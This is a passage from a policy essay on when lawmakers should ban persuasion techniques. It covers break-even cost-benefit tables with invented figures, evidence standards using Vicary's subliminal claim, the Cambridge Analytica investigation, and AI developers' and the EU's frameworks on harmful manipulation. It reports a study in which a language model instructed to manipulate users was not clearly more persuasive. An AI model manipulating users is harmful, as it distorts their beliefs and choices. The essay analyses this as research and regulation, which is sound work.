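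| What the law would ban | Chance that it works (*p*) | Harm if it works (*H*) | Expected harm (*p* × *H*) | Lawful uses lost (*V*) | Break-even chance | Does the ban pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashed messages | 1% | €50 million | €500,000 | €100,000 | 0.2% | Yes |
| All personalised persuasion | 40% | €1 billion | €400 million | €800 million | 80% | No |
| Personalised gambling offers to people who have tried to quit | 40% | €200 million | €80 million | €10 million | 5% | Yes |

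The expected harm from personalised persuasion is 800 times the expected harm from flashed messages, but only a ban on flashed messages would do more good than harm. Hardly anyone has a lawful use for flashed messages, so a 1% chance of harm is enough to justify banning them. Personalised persuasion includes reminders to take medicine, charity appeals, and advertisements for things that people are glad to find. A ban would end these uses too, so lawmakers should first be at least 80% sure that the technique does the harm they fear.

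The row on gambling offers shows that lawmakers can sometimes act without waiting for better evidence. Banning only the uses that do the most harm and have the least value lowers the break-even chance.

The calculation assumes that a ban would prevent all the harm. But honest companies would obey it and some criminals would not, so the public could lose every lawful use while avoiding only part of the harm. If a ban prevented only half the harm, the break-even chance for flashed messages would rise from 0.2% to 0.4%. For personalised persuasion it would rise to 160%, so a ban would do more harm than good even if the technique were certain to work.

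The result also depends on *H*, which people can exaggerate as easily as *p*. If someone claims that personalised persuasion could destroy democracy and puts the harm at €1 trillion, the break-even chance falls to 0.08%. Lawmakers should therefore ask for evidence of how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. They also have to put a value on political speech, which has no market price.

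Someone who thinks hidden influence is wrong in itself can add another term to the left-hand side for the wrong done by the attempt. If the public would pay €150,000 a year to prevent anyone from flashing messages at them, including ineffective ones, the ban on flashed messages would be worth its cost even if *p* were zero. The same term would make little difference to the case for a ban that cost €800 million.

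### Seven things a regulator could ask for

To estimate *p*, a regulator first needs an experiment with a comparison group, which Vicary's test lacked. It could then ask for seven more things:

| Evidence | Why it matters | Did Vicary have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | A team with nothing to sell can expose mistakes, fraud and lucky results | No. He kept his data secret, and the one reported repeat found no effect |
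| Preregistration | Researchers who publish their plan in advance can't pick the best-looking result afterwards | No, though hardly anyone did this in 1957 |
| A realistic choice | Pressing a button faster is not the same as buying something | Yes, if the test happened: customers spent their own money |
| A measure of awareness | People may have noticed the supposedly hidden message | No reported check |
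| Comparison with ordinary persuasion | A poster might work just as well | No |
| A lasting effect | The influence might fade before it can matter | No, though it had to last only until people reached the counter |
| A link to harm | Many influences change nothing important | No. He claimed only to have sold more popcorn and Coca-Cola |

Vicary's claim therefore had at most one of the seven. That one also made his story so persuasive, because real sales in a cinema sound more convincing than a laboratory test.

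Replications and preregistered studies help a regulator decide whether to believe a result, as long as the failures are reported too. For example, the negotiation guidelines that Replication Index criticised cited Bargh's 1996 paper without mentioning the problems replicating it. A regulator who relied on such a summary would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

How much a ban would reduce influence depends on how the technique compares with ordinary persuasion. In the policy experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, the model told to manipulate people was not clearly more influential than the one without that instruction, so a ban on manipulative instructions would not have removed the influence. It might still be right to ban such instructions because of what they do to users, but not because they are more persuasive.

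Evidence about one subject may not apply to another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's account of the same research, reports that a model's success in one area did not predict its success in another, and that it was least effective at harmful manipulation on health. A regulator who wanted to restrict chatbots that discuss medicine could not simply rely on the results for investments. Google DeepMind has released the materials other researchers need to replicate the experiments.

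A link to serious harm is the hardest to establish, because researchers can't deliberately seriously harm people to test a technique. King writes that the company is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs, where people might be easier to influence. Much of the evidence will have to come from ordinary use. A company that gives half its users a new feature and compares them with the rest is running a large experiment, but outsiders may never see the results.

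### Cambridge Analytica and the incentive to exaggerate

A company that sells influence has a reason to make its techniques sound powerful. Cambridge Analytica, part of the British group SCL, became notorious in 2018 for using Facebook data to build personality profiles of American voters. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, collected the data through a personality quiz app that about 300,000 people used. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook estimated that it took data from up to 87 million people in total. Kogan's company passed data on about 30 million US voters to SCL.

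Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents in its investigation. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that SCL's marketing claim to have "over 5,000 data points per individual" on 230 million American adults appeared to be exaggerated. Records from September 2015 listed one set of consumer data with 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people. The personality inventories covered 30 million people, with only ten data points per person.

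SCL's methods were mostly ordinary too. The ICO found that the company relied on widely used, freely available software, and it saw no sign of special technology. SCL's models had some success at predicting the traits of people in their training data, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees doubted the predictions and worried that the company's public claims were quite different from what it was doing.

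This is good evidence that Cambridge Analytica exaggerated, but it doesn't show that the advertisements failed. The ICO examined how the company handled data and made predictions, and did not test whether anyone changed their vote. It suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which data, if any, a particular campaign had used.

A former member of the parliamentary committee that had questioned the ICO wrote in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was too narrow. It left out, for example, a Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting. Even crude targeting could matter in a close election if it kept enough people at home.

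The authorities could punish the companies without proving that the profiles had changed votes, which would have been far harder than proving the offences they penalised. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and SCL Elections had to pay £18,000 for failing to comply with an order from the ICO. SCL's director, Alexander Nix, was disqualified from running companies for seven years. These penalties concerned data handling and business conduct, which investigators could establish from records.

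A law could require any company that advertises a way to change people's behaviour to give the regulator the evidence behind its claim. Such a law would have required Vicary in 1957 to produce his sales records or admit that he had none. If a company has strong evidence, the regulator needs to see it even more.

### What AI developers test

Developers of general-purpose chatbots have more reason to play down manipulation than to boast about it. They also have the best data on it, because they can see what their systems wrote to millions of people and how those people responded.

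Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and AI systems acting autonomously. It rated each risk on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

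One critic told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether the company was putting revenue first. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new policy, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks for further research. But a safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune that the company could reasonably handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He said persuasion was hard to test before release and a much vaguer risk than help with a chemical attack.

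Manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks but calls the company's approach to it "exploratory". It sets three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is often better than testing it beforehand, especially for organised influence campaigns.

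That view is reasonable for organised campaigns, since investigators may recognise them from how groups of accounts behave. It is less convincing for a chatbot that gradually changes the opinions of ordinary users who have broken no rules. Monitoring would have to measure those changes and could discover harm only after people had suffered it.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its safety policy covers (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), describes a critical level at which a model could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, which could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company sets warning levels below the critical one and tests models before their first public release. If a model reaches the critical level, the company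 must show that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model publicly.

This level is also exploratory, and the company gives no number for a "substantial" change. The company does not recommend the most expensive protections against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself. Its published experiments used recruited participants in a controlled setting, and King warns that the results may not predict what happens in ordinary use. Records from the company's own users could help show whether they do.

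### What the EU's code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can follow it to comply with some of their duties under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, its drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A chatbot that harmed one lonely man would not meet this definition, though a similar effect on a large population might.

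Companies that follow the code must test for this risk before release, using methods at least as good as the best available. Their tests must have no serious flaws, provide information about behaviour outside the test, and produce results that others can reproduce. These requirements overlap with the seven kinds of evidence, but the code does not specifically require preregistration or a comparison with ordinary persuasion.

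The code requires monitoring after release in addition to testing. It also requires measurable danger levels for harmful manipulation, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public framework has no such levels, but it is only a summary, and the full version that EU officials can see may include them. If it does not, OpenAI would appear to fall short of the code.

Outside evaluators must also test a model unless the company can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not punish them for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

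This access lets outsiders test a model's capabilities, but it doesn't give them records of how the model has affected users. The code mentions cooperation with researchers and privacy-preserving analysis of conversations only as examples of how a company might monitor its models. A company must tell the EU's AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved in someone's death, or within 15 days of learning that it was involved in serious harm to physical or mental health. These reports may reveal the worst cases, but a regulator can't use them to tell whether users would have been better off with a different chatbot.

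### Matching the rule to the evidence

Lawmakers can regulate a technique before there is enough evidence to ban it. They can start with rules that cost little and produce better evidence, then add stricter ones if the evidence supports them.

When the evidence is weak, regulators could require disclosure and access to data. A company that personalises political messages, for example, would have to tell users that it does so and who is paying. It would also have to let approved researchers study which messages it sent to which kinds of people, with names removed. Labels have done little to protect people in experiments, so this rule would be useful mainly for what researchers learned from the data.

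Moderate evidence might consist of several sound experiments that show an effect on realistic choices but no serious harm. It would justify making companies test the technique and publish the results. For example, a company whose companion app pleads with users to stay might have to compare users who receive the pleas with users who don't, over months rather than minutes. The company would measure sleep and contact with friends as well as time spent in the app, and an independent team would check the analysis.

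A technique would be banned only if there were strong evidence that it causes serious harm, or if it had no legitimate use. Flashed advertisements could qualify on the second ground, even though the evidence that they work is weak. So could an AI financial adviser that secretly steers customers towards products that are bad for them.

Grady would probably object to banning anything on the second ground, since regulators may fail to foresee good uses. Lawmakers could partly meet this objection by allowing hidden stimuli when people have agreed to them, as the EU's Guidelines do for a language-learning app. A ban on flashed advertisements would then still allow most of the products on Grady's list.

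One weakness of graded rules is that the companies they apply to control much of the evidence that would lead to stricter rules. A company could delay its tests, design them badly or keep the results to itself. To discourage this, the law could shift the burden of proof when a company refuses to provide data that it clearly has. The regulator could then assume that the data are unfavourable until the company shows otherwise. A small company that had never collected the data would need different treatment, or the rule would punish it for knowing less about its users.

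Rules should also become less strict when the evidence weakens. The FCC's notice on subliminal messages has been in place since 1974, and nobody has had much reason to remove it because it costs so little. By contrast, using the invented figures in the table, a mistaken ban on personalised persuasion would cost the public €800 million for every year that lawmakers failed to review it.
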